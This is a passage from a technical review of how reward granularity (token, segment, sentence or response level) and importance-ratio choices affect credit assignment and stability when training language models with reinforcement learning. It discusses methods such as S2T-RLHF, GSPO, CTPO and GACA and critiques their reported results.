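Li and colleagues use segment rewards to choose which parts of an answer to train on. They start a new segment where the token reward changes sharply, then compare the sign of each segment's reward with the sign for the whole answer. Training uses only the segments with rewards above a baseline $b$ in a preferred answer, and only those at or below $b$ in a rejected one. A mask sets the contribution of all other tokens to zero.

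If a judge rejects the flawed seasons answer and the token rewards are accurate, the policy learns only from the false sentence. The true sentences have positive rewards, so the mask excludes them from training. But if the same false sentence appears in an answer that wins for other reasons, the mask excludes that sentence, and the policy isn't penalized for it.

Training only on segments where two signals agree can reduce noise. Suppose the verdict on the response has the wrong sign for 30% of segments, and the segment rewards have the wrong sign for 20%, independently of the verdict. The signals agree on 62% of segments, and both are wrong on 6%. About 10% of the segments used in training therefore push the policy in the wrong direction, compared with 30% when training on the verdict alone. The other 38% of segments go unused. If one reward model supplies both signals, its errors will often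 coincide and the benefit will be smaller.

To keep small fluctuations from creating too many segments, Li and colleagues borrow an idea from electronics. A Schmitt trigger is a switch with two thresholds. It turns on when a signal rises above the upper threshold and turns off only when the signal falls below the lower one. Their version sorts tokens into three classes:

$$M(t)=\begin{cases}1 & r_t>b+\delta\\ 0 & b-\delta\le r_t\le b+\delta\\ -1 & r_t<b-\delta\end{cases}$$

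With $b = 0$, $\delta = 0.2$ and five token rewards of 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.6, a single threshold at zero would switch between good and bad three times. The rule above classes the first token as good, the last as bad, and the three between them as neutral. A real Schmitt trigger keeps its previous state in the middle band, so it would class the first four tokens as good.

A wider neutral band excludes more noise, but also more tokens that are only slightly good or bad. If a token's true reward equals the baseline and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single threshold at the baseline labels it bad half the time, while a band with $\delta = 1$ does so only 16% of the time.

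Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with and without the mask and averaged its accuracy over twelve benchmarks. The average before training was 79.5%.

| Training method | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| PPO | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.6% | 80.5% |

The average gain is 1.3 points. For DPO, two of the twelve benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and the coding test HumanEval, account for 93% of the gain. Li and colleagues also had three annotators and GPT-4 judge responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The mask typically raised the win rate against the base model by about 10 points, to as much as 86%.

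The mask may also help simply because it removes many tokens from the update, so the policy may change less and forget less of what it knew. This explanation is plausible because PPO and rejection sampling lowered the average score without the mask. Masking the same number of tokens at random would test it.

Li and colleagues argue against dividing text by punctuation, partly because they found that step supervision did worse than whole-response supervision on general tasks. They point out that a sentence can depend on its context or correct itself, as in "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". Scoring the first half alone would penalise a correct statement.

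The labels may also have contributed to this result. Annotators scored each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the examples Li and colleagues print, most scores are 4, for both preferred and rejected answers. A process reward model can learn little from labels that rarely differ, so the result does not show that every kind of sentence-level supervision would fail on these tasks.

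### What the comparisons isolate

Few of these experiments change only the size of the unit:

| Comparison | Reward model | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, groups and single tokens | Same | How far $\lambda$ carries a reward, and how the critic's predictions enter |
| Yin and colleagues, segments and whole responses | Different | Normalisation, total reward and a limit on critic updates |
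| Yin and colleagues, segment rewards and their average at the end | Same | Normalisation, and a sum instead of an average |
| Sentence rewards and their total at the end | Same | Only the timing of the reward |
| Li and colleagues, with and without the mask | Same | The number of tokens in the update |

The sentence-level comparison is the best controlled, and its gain after correcting for length is also modest. Like the RTO experiment on timing, it shows that giving the same total reward in smaller pieces can help, but it does not test the effect of less reliable labels.

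When a method has several parts, its gain may also come from something other than the segments. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH, which divides mathematical reasoning at the points where a model commits to an answer before continuing to think. A segment gets a positive advantage if it ends in a correct answer and a negative one if it ends in a wrong answer. DASH also gives partial credit to solutions that reach the right answer and then abandon it.

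With a 4B Nemotron model, DASH averaged 57.5% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for GRPO. Removing the partial credit but keeping the segment advantages lowered accuracy to 54.6%, below GRPO.

### How each boundary rule fails

Splitting text at punctuation takes little compute and doesn't depend on noisy rewards. It works poorly for code and mathematics, where a dot may be part of a decimal or a function call, and the marks to split at vary between languages. A trained segmenter such as SaT handles these cases better. But no sentence splitter can separate the true and false parts of "The Earth is closest to the Sun in January, so January is warm everywhere".

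Fixed-length groups need no language-specific rules, but their boundaries don't follow meaning. Groups of five tokens line up with the sentences in the seasons answer only because we assumed 15 tokens per sentence, and one extra word at the beginning would shift every later boundary. Misaligned groups may do little harm if the tokens in each group only share an advantage, as in MA-RLHF. But if each group had its own reward, some rewards would cover both true and false text.

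A model can be uncertain about wording as well as meaning. It may be unsure whether to write that the Earth's axis "leans", "tilts" or "slants", but the choice does not affect the explanation. *RREDCoT* (2026) calls this the trap of synonyms. It first splits the text at generic markers such as line breaks, then merges the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) starts from the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy and keeps those that signal a new stage of reasoning, such as "thus" or "however". It also requires a minimum distance between boundaries and places them at sentence ends.

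An entropy cutoff can also miss a decisive choice between two words. If a model gives "closest" and "farthest" a 50% chance each, the entropy is 0.69, below Yin and colleagues' cutoff of 1.75. Their rule would not start a segment there, although that word determines whether the sentence is true.

Of the four rules, only reward jumps use estimated quality, so they work best when token rewards are reliable. Noise creates false jumps, and a gradual decline may contain no large jump. The same error can affect both the boundary and the reward. If the reward model scores a harmless phrase wrongly, the phrase may become a separate segment with a negative score.

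Some tasks have more natural boundaries. For agents that use tools, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) separates the request to a tool, the extraction of useful information from its output, and the final answer. A critic estimates the chance of success at each boundary, and the change in that estimate across a segment is the segment's advantage. A good search query can therefore earn credit even if the model then misreads the results. The method depends on an accurate critic, and ordinary prose doesn't divide into steps like these.

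*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the choice of a segment from its reward. An AI judge proposes a segment that may have been decisive, and the method samples continuations from both ends to estimate how much the chance of success rose across it. The segment gets a bonus proportional to the estimated rise, or none if the estimate is zero or negative. This limits the damage from a bad proposal, but counting only the rises introduces a bias. If the true chance is 50% at both ends and the method samples eight continuations from each, random error alone gives an irrelevant segment an average rise of about 0.1 when falls count as zero.

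## Effects on training stability

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) shows reinforcement learning runs in which a language model improves for hundreds of updates before the gradient surges and its scores drop sharply. More gradual warning signs include an objective that swings from one update to the next and a KL divergence that keeps rising while the reward falls. Reward granularity affects stability because it helps determine which tokens an update makes more or less likely, and by how much.

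### One advantage for the whole answer

With a single reward at the end, it makes no difference whether we treat the seasons answer as one action or as 90. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that the basic policy gradient is the same in both cases, because the reward still to come is the same final score at every token. If $A$ is the answer's advantage and $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability, the update is

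$$\hat g = A\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

GRPO pushes the probability of every token in an answer in the same direction, so penalising the flawed answer also makes its true sentences less likely, including words the model was almost certain to write.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that lowering the probability of likely tokens is especially dangerous for stability. It grouped tokens by the sign of their advantage and the probability the model had assigned them, then trained on selected groups. Training only on likely tokens collapsed quickly, while training only on tokens with negative advantages learned fast and collapsed later. Both selections contain likely tokens with negative advantages, which makes those tokens a plausible source of the instability. The mathematics of the update fits this explanation. Raising the probability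 of a token already at 99% changes little, but lowering it makes the token's gradient larger, so the next update has more effect. Accurate sentence-level rewards would keep true sentences from being penalized in this way.

The size of the update also depends on length. If token gradients are uncorrelated and have an average squared size of $s^2$, the squared size of the update is $A^2Ts^2$. If they all point the same way, it is $A^2T^2s^2$. The update from a 10,000-token solution is therefore about 11 times as large as the update from the 90-token answer in the first case, and 111 times as large in the second. Jang describes quadratic growth as the worst case. *COPC* (2026) gives an exact formula for the variance, which includes a covariance term for every pair of tokens (4,005 terms for 90 tokens).

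One measurement suggests that these covariances are small. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) computed the gradients of 128 Qwen2.5-7B responses to the same mathematics question. In the layer plotted, the squared distance from the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to response length.

GRPO limits the influence of long responses by dividing each response's update by its length. As a result, a false sentence in a long answer gets a smaller penalty than the same sentence in a short one, and updates shrink as responses grow during training. Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by a constant, avoids this bias, but its updates are noisier relative to their size. VL Norm weights responses by the inverse of their length and then rescales the weights to a fixed total. On an arithmetic puzzle, VL Norm took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that DAPO, another GRPO variant, reached in 1,000.

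Li, Xu and colleagues also keep one reward per response, but subtract a different baseline at each token position. The baseline is an average of the group's rewards, weighted toward responses with larger accumulated gradients. With this change, training with four responses per prompt performed as well as training with 32. Some of the instability of response-level rewards can therefore be removed without finer feedback.

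Finer feedback can also reduce noise. As Jang points out, a token cannot have influenced earlier rewards, so an algorithm can exclude them from that token's credit. Suppose each of the six sentence rewards has an independent error with variance $v$. A token in the first sentence receives all six errors and a token in the last receives one, so the average variance is $3.5v$. A response-level score with error variance $\sigma^2$ gives every token that variance. By this calculation, sentence rewards give less noisy advantages only if $v$ is below about $0.29\sigma^2$.

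### How uneven token weights enlarge an update

Methods that split a score among tokens usually give some tokens far more than others. The effect on the size of the update follows from a short derivation of our own. Let token $t$ have the advantage $A\,m_t$, where the weights $m_t$ have a mean of 1. If token gradients are uncorrelated and equally large,

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|A\sum_t m_t g_t\right\|^2 = A^2s^2\sum_t m_t^2 = A^2Ts^2\,(1+\text{CV}^2)$$

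The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so equal weights have a CV of 0. If a tenth of the tokens share all the weight equally, each has a weight of 10, the squared update grows tenfold, and the typical step is 3.2 times as long.

Concentrating weight on a few tokens can help or harm training, depending on which tokens get it. Suppose nine of the 90 tokens determine an answer's quality. Moving all the weight to those nine makes the useful part of the update ten times as large and the random part only 3.2 times as large. Moving it to nine irrelevant tokens increases the random part by the same factor and removes the useful part. Gradient clipping can shorten the step, but it can't restore the useful part.

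*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning meaningfully changes the model's predictions at only a small share of tokens, and that the performance gains depend on those tokens, so concentrated weights are not necessarily a mistake.

The tenfold figure also depends on the two assumptions about gradients. If every pair of token gradients has a correlation of 0.1, the squared update for a 90-token answer grows only 1.8-fold, because the part of the update that the tokens share depends on their total weight, not on how that weight is divided among them.

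Gradients also differ in size. Li, Xu and colleagues approximate a token's squared gradient by

$$1 - 2p + \sum_v q_v^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the token the model wrote and the $q_v$ are the probabilities of all possible tokens. If the model is choosing between two words with a 50% chance each, this is 0.5. If it wrote a word with a 99% chance and the alternative had 1%, it is 0.0002. Extra weight on an undecided word such as "closest" therefore enlarges the update much more than extra weight on a predictable full stop.

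### How S2T-RLHF divides the credit

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that very fine-grained rewards amplify noise when preferences are noisy and apply only to whole responses. Their method, sentence-to-token RLHF (S2T), first divides credit among sentences and then lets it vary within limits between the tokens of each sentence. It uses an ordinary reward model and needs no new labels.

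To estimate how much each sentence matters, S2T makes up to three altered copies of it, each with one word deleted, usually a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The reward model scores the whole answer with each altered sentence. S2T records the resulting changes in the score and in the language model's internal representation of the sentence, then fits an influence vector $v_i$ that predicts the change in score from the change in representation. The vector has thousands of entries but is fitted to at most three observations, so the penalty that keeps the entries small largely determines their values.

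A bargaining rule then turns the influence vectors into shares. In game theory, Nash bargaining divides a joint gain so as to maximise the product of what each party receives, which prevents any party from ending up with almost nothing. S2T computes the overlap $M_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$ between every two sentences and searches for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i\,\beta_i = 1, \qquad u_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\beta_j$$

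Sentence $i$ receives a share $\omega_i = u_i/\sum_j u_j$ of the credit. If the vectors don't overlap, each share is proportional to the length of the sentence's vector. In the seasons answer, if the false sentence's vector is five times as long as each of the others, it gets half the credit and each true sentence gets a tenth.

These shares measure how strongly the score responds to a sentence, but not whether the sentence helps or harms the answer. Reversing all the influence vectors leaves every $M_{ij}$, and therefore every share, unchanged. So a true sentence that greatly improves the answer can have a large share, and it receives a large penalty if the answer as a whole scores badly.

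Within each sentence, a small neural network gives every token a positive number, and dividing by the sentence's total yields shares $c_{s,t}$ that add up to 1. The network learns during reinforcement learning, without token labels. A token's weight $w_t$ is its sentence's share times its own share within the sentence. S2T then mixes these weights with the ordinary advantage $A$:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

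Here $\bar w$ is the mean weight, and $\lambda$ controls how much the weights count. Clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits. The paper's lists of settings include neither $\lambda$ nor the limits, so this example assumes $\lambda = 0.5$ and an upper limit of 2. In the seasons answer, with equal token shares within each sentence, the ratio is 3 for the false sentence, which is clipped to 2, and 0.6 for the others. If $A = -1$, the tokens in the false sentence get −1.5 and those in the true sentences get −0.8.

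The bound on the multiplier is probably the part of the method that matters most for stability. These limits keep the multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5. If it still averages 1, the squared update can grow by at most 25% under the assumptions of our derivation, compared with tenfold when a tenth of the tokens receive all the weight.

### Preference results

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They compared S2T with standard RLHF, with ABC and SCAR (which split the score by attention weights and Shapley values, respectively), and with two partial versions of S2T. One has only the sentence shares, and the other has only the token weights and gives every sentence an equal share. GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, each judged the answers. Each cell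 gives S2T's wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini | RM-Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 53.0%, 36.5% | 51.1%, 39.5% |
| ABC | 51.5%, 38.0% | 48.7%, 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1%, 43.1% | 45.8%, 44.1% |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5%, 35.4% | 49.5%, 44.6% |
| Token weights only | 48.6%, 41.6% | 52.2%, 43.5% |

S2T won more often than it lost in every comparison, although its lead over SCAR was small with both judges. On prompts from four other datasets, it beat standard RLHF on all four but lost to ABC on two and to SCAR on one.

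The case for using sentences rather than tokens depends on stability, because the sentence level did not clearly produce better answers. Against standard RLHF, the version with only token weights won 51.4% of comparisons and lost 38.8%, while the version with only sentence shares won 48.5% and lost 39.1%.

S2T also takes longer to train than standard RLHF, at 21.2 seconds per training step compared with 11.7. ABC took 13.2 seconds and SCAR took 27.0. Scoring the altered sentences took 8.8 seconds of each S2T step, and the bargaining took only 0.1.

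### Stability across three seeds

Chen and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and reported results for an early window (steps 0 to 1,000) and a late one (steps 5,000 to 6,000). Objective change is the average absolute change in PPO's objective from one logged step to the next.

| Method | Objective change, early | Objective change, late | KL, early | KL, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
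| Standard RLHF | 0.01134 ± 0.03368 | 0.01106 ± 0.02562 | 0.00405 | 0.00523 |
| Sentence shares only | 0.00132 ± 0.02201 | 0.00870 ± 0.02125 | 0.00372 | 0.00619 |
| Token weights only | 0.00622 ± 0.02341 | 0.00952 ± 0.01699 | 0.00455 | 0.00902 |
| S2T | 0.00101 ± 0.01299 | 0.00719 ± 0.01361 | 0.00418 | 0.00837 |

Early in training, the objective changed 91% less with S2T than with standard RLHF. Late in training, the reduction was only 35%.

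The spreads are larger than the differences between methods. They must include variation between steps, because standard deviations across the three seeds couldn't be this large. An average absolute change is never negative, and three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.00101 have a standard deviation of at most 0.00175, well below the reported 0.01299. Readers therefore can't tell from the table how much the three runs differed.

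Other measures are less favourable. The paper treats lower variance of reward scores within a batch as better, and standard RLHF had the lowest variance in both windows. In the late window it was 0.24 for standard RLHF and 0.45 for S2T. Chen and colleagues argue that this measures how much the scores of different answers vary, not how unstable the updates are. That is reasonable, but it makes the measure weak evidence for or against any method.

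The KL results are also inconsistent. The main text says that S2T moved furthest from the reference model late in training and treats this as a sign of effective learning. In the late-training table, however, the version with only token weights moved furthest, and the appendix treats S2T's smaller movement as a sign of control. The early KL for sentence shares alone is 0.00372 in one table and 0.00572 in another, though the rows appear to describe the same method. S2T's early KL of 0.00418 lies between these values, so it is unclear whether S2T or sentence shares alone stayed closer to the reference model.

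The version with only token weights is also an imperfect test of token-level credit because it gives every sentence an equal share. A token in a 5-token sentence has, on average, four times the weight of one in a 20-token sentence. Chen and colleagues also tried shares proportional to sentence length, which remove this difference and leave only the token weights. This reduced the early objective change from 0.00622 to 0.00229, much closer to S2T's 0.00101. Much of the apparent instability of token weights may therefore come from the equal sentence shares.

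### Training at higher learning rates

The main experiments used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. Chen and colleagues also examined the first 500 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$, $8\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. At each rate, token weights alone produced the fastest rise in KL divergence and the largest fluctuations in the policy's entropy. S2T reduced both effects, but at the highest rate, standard RLHF and sentence shares alone typically stayed closer to the reference model than S2T did.

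Training the token-weighting network in advance didn't help and sometimes made rewards slightly more variable. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stability comes from the method's structure and limits rather than from what the network learns.

They also compared S2T with ABC and SCAR at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. KL divergence rose with all three methods, but more smoothly with S2T. ABC's KL divergence began to spike at around step 450. The reward stayed positive with S2T, but with ABC and SCAR it fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run.

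The sustained decline in the reward model's scores is a real failure, even though their zero point is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues present the run as an illustration, so it shows that collapse can happen but not how often. At more moderate settings, Chan and colleagues found ABC more stable than ordinary RLHF on long film reviews.

The run also doesn't isolate the effect of reward granularity, because S2T limits how much any token's advantage can differ from the response-level advantage, while ABC and SCAR have no such limit. Applying the same limit to ABC would test whether the limit alone prevents the collapse.

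### Is noise the cause?

Chen and colleagues' central claim is about noisy preferences, but they never varied the amount of noise. A direct test would reverse a known share of the preference labels, retrain the reward model, and compare credit assigned per response, per sentence and per token at each noise level. If the claim is right, token credit should lose its advantage, or become less stable, at lower noise levels than sentence credit. The existing experiments compare several ways of dividing one reward model's scores, so they can't separate the effects of preference noise from those of errors in the division or large token weights.

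Like other methods that redistribute a score, S2T can't correct a wrong total, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The multiplier in S2T's advantage formula is never negative, so a token's advantage can't have the opposite sign to the whole response's advantage.

The same property weakens the paper's theoretical explanation, which attributes instability under response-level rewards to three causes: advantages with the same sign, high variance for early tokens, and updates that grow with length. In the trained version, the advantages of all tokens in a response still have the same sign. The token weights also average about 1 before clipping, whatever the response's length, so updates still grow with length.

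The argument about early tokens also has a gap. The paper's main variance term, $\gamma^{2(T-t)}\,\text{Var}(R)$, is the same for all tokens when $\gamma = 1$ and smaller for early tokens when $\gamma < 1$. Early tokens can still have noisier advantages, but only because the critic predicts the final score less accurately at the start of an answer.

### Matching the importance ratio to the reward

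Reusing old answers can also add noise. PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch, so by the second update the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. To correct for this, they weight each token by its importance ratio, its new probability divided by its old one.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this correction fails at the token level. Importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but a response contains only one sample from each next-token distribution. The ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long responses. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, concludes that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Its algorithm, GSPO, gives the whole response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

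$$s = \left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

GSPO also clips whole responses. Suppose "farthest" becomes 50% more likely in a correct seasons answer with a positive advantage, and nothing else changes. GRPO, with the paper's upper limit of 1.27, stops training on that word but continues with the other 89. GSPO's ratio is $1.5^{1/90} \approx 1.0045$, above its limit of 1.0004, so it stops training on the entire answer. Averaging keeps the ratio close to 1, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a developer who copies GRPO's usual range of ±0.2 into GSPO will clip almost nothing.

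GRPO's ratios weight tokens unevenly. If the ratios average 1 and stay between 0.8 and 1.27, our formula implies that the squared update grows by at most about 5%. The larger risk comes from tokens with negative advantages, because GRPO doesn't cap their ratios. If such a token has become ten times as likely since the model wrote the answer, it gets ten times the penalty.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested GSPO on a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. One update changed about 10% of the active experts for the same response, which made token probabilities fluctuate. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay, which GRPO needed and which reuses the experts selected by the old policy. GSPO also performed better than GRPO on mathematics and programming with the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

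These experiments vary the unit of correction but not the unit of reward. GSPO still gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, and its first update from a fresh batch is identical to GRPO's because every ratio is 1. Developers can also choose the two units separately, as in the GSPO-token variant, which combines the response-level ratio with a different advantage for each token for uses such as multi-turn conversations.

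### Replies to GSPO

Later that year, the Qwen team gave a more favourable account of token-level updates. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they write each token ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and expand the product:

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

Token-level training optimises the right-hand side, so it approximates the response-level objective as long as the policy has barely changed. If each token in the seasons answer becomes 0.1% more likely, the product is 1.094 and the approximation gives 1.090. If each becomes 1% more likely, the product is 2.45 and the approximation gives 1.90.

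The team tested this with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The software that generates answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. When the team used each batch for only one update, training was most stable with a simple token-level method that corrected for this difference. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed. Dividing by response length kept training stable but gave worse results. When the team reused batches, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or Routing Replay. Token-level updates can be stable when the old and new policies stay close. The team left clipping of whole responses for later work, so the paper doesn't compare it with token-level clipping.

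*VESPO* (2026) and *ReSPO* (2026) criticise GSPO's length normalisation because it gives the same weight to two responses with the same average change per token, even if their total probabilities have changed by very different amounts. With an upper limit of 1.0004, a 90-token answer can become about 4% more likely before GSPO clips it, while a 10,000-token solution can become about 55 times as likely. Both papers therefore base their weights on the unnormalised ratio and use a smooth function to limit extreme values.

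*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) proposes an importance ratio intermediate between the token-level and response-level ratios. Its method, CTPO, multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to and including the current one. A token's probability depends only on the tokens before it, so including the ratios of later tokens would only add variance. Because the product varies more as the text gets longer, CTPO widens its clipping limits in proportion to the square root of the token's position.

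Two Qwen3 models were trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. The second column shows the ratio for token 60 of the seasons answer if every token becomes 0.1% more likely. The other columns show average accuracy on four competition benchmarks.

| Method | Ratio at token 60 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.001 | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 1.001 | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| CTPO | 1.062 | 51.4% | 58.8% |

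GSPO beat GRPO by 4.5 points on the smaller model but by less than 1 on the larger one. CTPO did best on both. Its clipping rule seems to matter more than its ratio, since with fixed clipping limits it scored 55.7% on the larger model, almost the same as GSPO.

The proof that CTPO's ratio is unbiased also doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, because the proof assumes that a token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. In the experiments, every token received the advantage of the finished response, which also depends on later text written by the old policy.

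Two other papers object that using a single ratio for a whole response hides differences within it. *HISPO* (2026) computes a ratio for each segment and sets the segment boundaries based on the model's uncertainty. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines token and response ratios and argues that GSPO's narrow clipping limits can also slow learning.

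## Setting the level from the data during training

A developer who fixes one level of granularity before training applies it to every part of every answer, although fine feedback is more reliable in some places than in others. Segmenting text at jumps in the token reward adapts the boundaries to the data, and some training schedules phase out process rewards over time. Other methods compute coarse and fine estimates of credit together and adjust the weight of each during training.

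### The best mixture of two estimates

Let $E$ be a coarse estimate of an action's advantage, $S$ a fine one, and $\lambda$ the weight on the fine one. The mixture $(1-\lambda)E+\lambda S$ has an expected squared error of

$$(1-\lambda)^2M_E+\lambda^2M_S+2\lambda(1-\lambda)\chi$$

$M_E$ and $M_S$ are the mean squared errors of the two estimates. The cross-moment $\chi$ is the average product of their errors, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that the error is lowest at

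$$\lambda^\star=\frac{M_E-\chi}{M_E+M_S-2\chi}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. With $M_E=1$ and $\chi=0.2$, the formula gives:

| Error of the fine estimate, $M_S$ | Best weight on it | Error of the mixture | Error of the better estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1 |

Even a fine estimate with twice the error of the coarse one gets almost a third of the weight, because some of their errors cancel. The best weight on the fine estimate falls to zero when $\chi$ is as large as $M_E$, which happens if the fine estimate repeats every error of the coarse one and adds unrelated errors of its own.

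Suppose $M_S$ is 0.5 for half the decisions and 2 for the other half. The best single weight is 0.43, which gives an average error of 0.65. Giving each decision its own best weight lowers the error to 0.59, but assigning the same two weights at random raises it to 0.75. Varying the weight therefore helps only if some signal shows where the fine estimate is reliable, and with a poor signal it can give a larger error than using a single weight.

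### Mixing credit by surprise

Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment (GACA) applies this idea to language model agents that act over many turns. It works in four steps:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. As in GRPO, the episode advantage compares the result of each attempt with the rest of the group. A step with an invalid action loses a further 0.1.
2. GACA looks for steps at which the agent saw exactly the same observation and compares the discounted reward that followed. The result is the step advantage. If a step has no match, GACA compares it with all steps from the same task.
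3. It measures how surprising each response was to the model that wrote it. The surprise $H_t$ is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, and dividing it by the average for the attempt gives a score $c_t$.
4. The weight on the step advantage is $\lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1)$.

Suppose two attempts reach the same kitchen and both succeed, one 4 steps later and the other 14. With a success reward of 1 and GACA's discount of 0.95, the returns from the kitchen are 0.81 and 0.49. The episode advantage is nearly the same for both attempts, but the step advantage is higher for the choice that led to the quicker finish. Comparing steps this way can also mislead, because an agent may see the same kitchen before and after finding the object it needs.

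A response of average surprise gets a weight of 0.75 on the step advantage, and one with twice the average surprise gets a weight of 1. The weight never falls below 0.5. The probabilities are already available from training, so the score and the mixing add only 0.09 seconds to an iteration of about 372 seconds.

The developers tested the rule on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

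| Weight on the step advantage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 (episode only) | 85.94% |
| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (step only) | 84.60% |
| Set by surprise, average about 0.75 | 96.88% |
| Set by surprise, then shuffled within each attempt | 88.54% |

A fixed mixture accounts for 7.1 of the 10.9 points gained over episode credit alone, and adapting the weight adds the other 3.8. Although the shuffled weights average about 0.75, they did worse than a fixed weight of 0.75, which is consistent with the calculation for random weights.

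These figures are uncertain, partly because GACA's result comes from a single training run. Its average covers three random seeds, but they apply only to the evaluation. The developers evaluated the model every 5 updates for 300 updates and reported the checkpoint with the highest score on those same evaluations. At update 150, the three evaluations of one checkpoint ranged from 89.1% to 97.7%, so a gap of 3.8 points could be partly due to chance. Choosing the best checkpoint inflated the adaptive result only slightly, since the final checkpoint still completed 96.09% of the tasks.

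The experiment also has no preference noise, because the environment itself reports whether the agent succeeded. The errors in the step advantage come from small samples and imperfect matches.

### What surprise has to do with the best weight

The argument for using surprise has two steps. A surprising response suggests that the model was choosing among several different actions, and if those actions differ in value, coarse credit misses more. The developers checked both steps in pairs of states from 32 tasks. At each state, they sampled 32 new responses to measure how often the actions differed. They sampled 8 more responses and continued the task twice from each to compare the actions' values.

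Two sampled responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising state of each pair, compared with 10.4% at the other. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 2.5 to 13.3 points, which supports the first link. The second link lacks support, because the estimated variation in action values was lower at the more surprising states (0.17 versus 0.25) and the interval for the difference extends well to both sides of zero.

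Neither measurement shows how reliable the feedback is. The argument for a higher weight assumes that the noise in both estimates stays the same while action values vary. If step comparisons are also noisier where the model is uncertain, the best weight for those steps could be lower. Unusual wording also raises GACA's score, because GACA measures the surprise of the whole response, including the reasoning before the action.

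Other methods treat uncertainty as a source of noise. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) assumes that when the model is uncertain, one sampled token represents the alternatives poorly, which makes the gradient noisy at that position. It therefore uses the entropy at each position to adjust how much that position contributes.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, reduce the credit of a token only if it is much more surprising than the model's own uncertainty would lead one to expect. If the token had probability $p$ and the prediction had entropy $H$, its risk score is

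$$-\log p-H-\log(1/\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Take $\alpha=0.5$. When the model gives "closest" and "farthest" 50% each, surprise and entropy are equal, so the score is negative and the token keeps its full credit. When the model gives one word 99% and writes the other, the score is 3.9, and the token loses nearly as much credit as the method allows. Only tokens in successful answers lose credit. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 43.8% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

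Lou and colleagues' rule conflicts with GACA less than it seems to, because at surprising points both rely less on the verdict for the whole attempt. GACA replaces part of that verdict with a local comparison, while Lou and colleagues' rule has no local estimate and only reduces the praise.

A model can also generate text identifying where credit should begin. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews its own attempt, identifies the turn where the trouble started, and tries again from there with written advice. Training removes the advice and excludes the turns before that point from the update. If the model correctly identifies the fourth sentence of the seasons answer, the three true sentences before it are not penalized, but if it picks the fifth, the false fourth sentence also goes unpenalized. The method achieved relative improvements of 5% to 52% over its baselines,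 but it also adds retries and enlarges positive advantages, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the credit rule.

### Token weights when preference labels are wrong

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses wrong preference labels. DPO compares two answers by adding up how far training has shifted the probabilities of their tokens. PORT gives each position's contribution its own weight, so the model can still learn something from a doubtful pair.

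Zhu and colleagues first derive the weights that minimise an upper bound on the bias from wrong labels:

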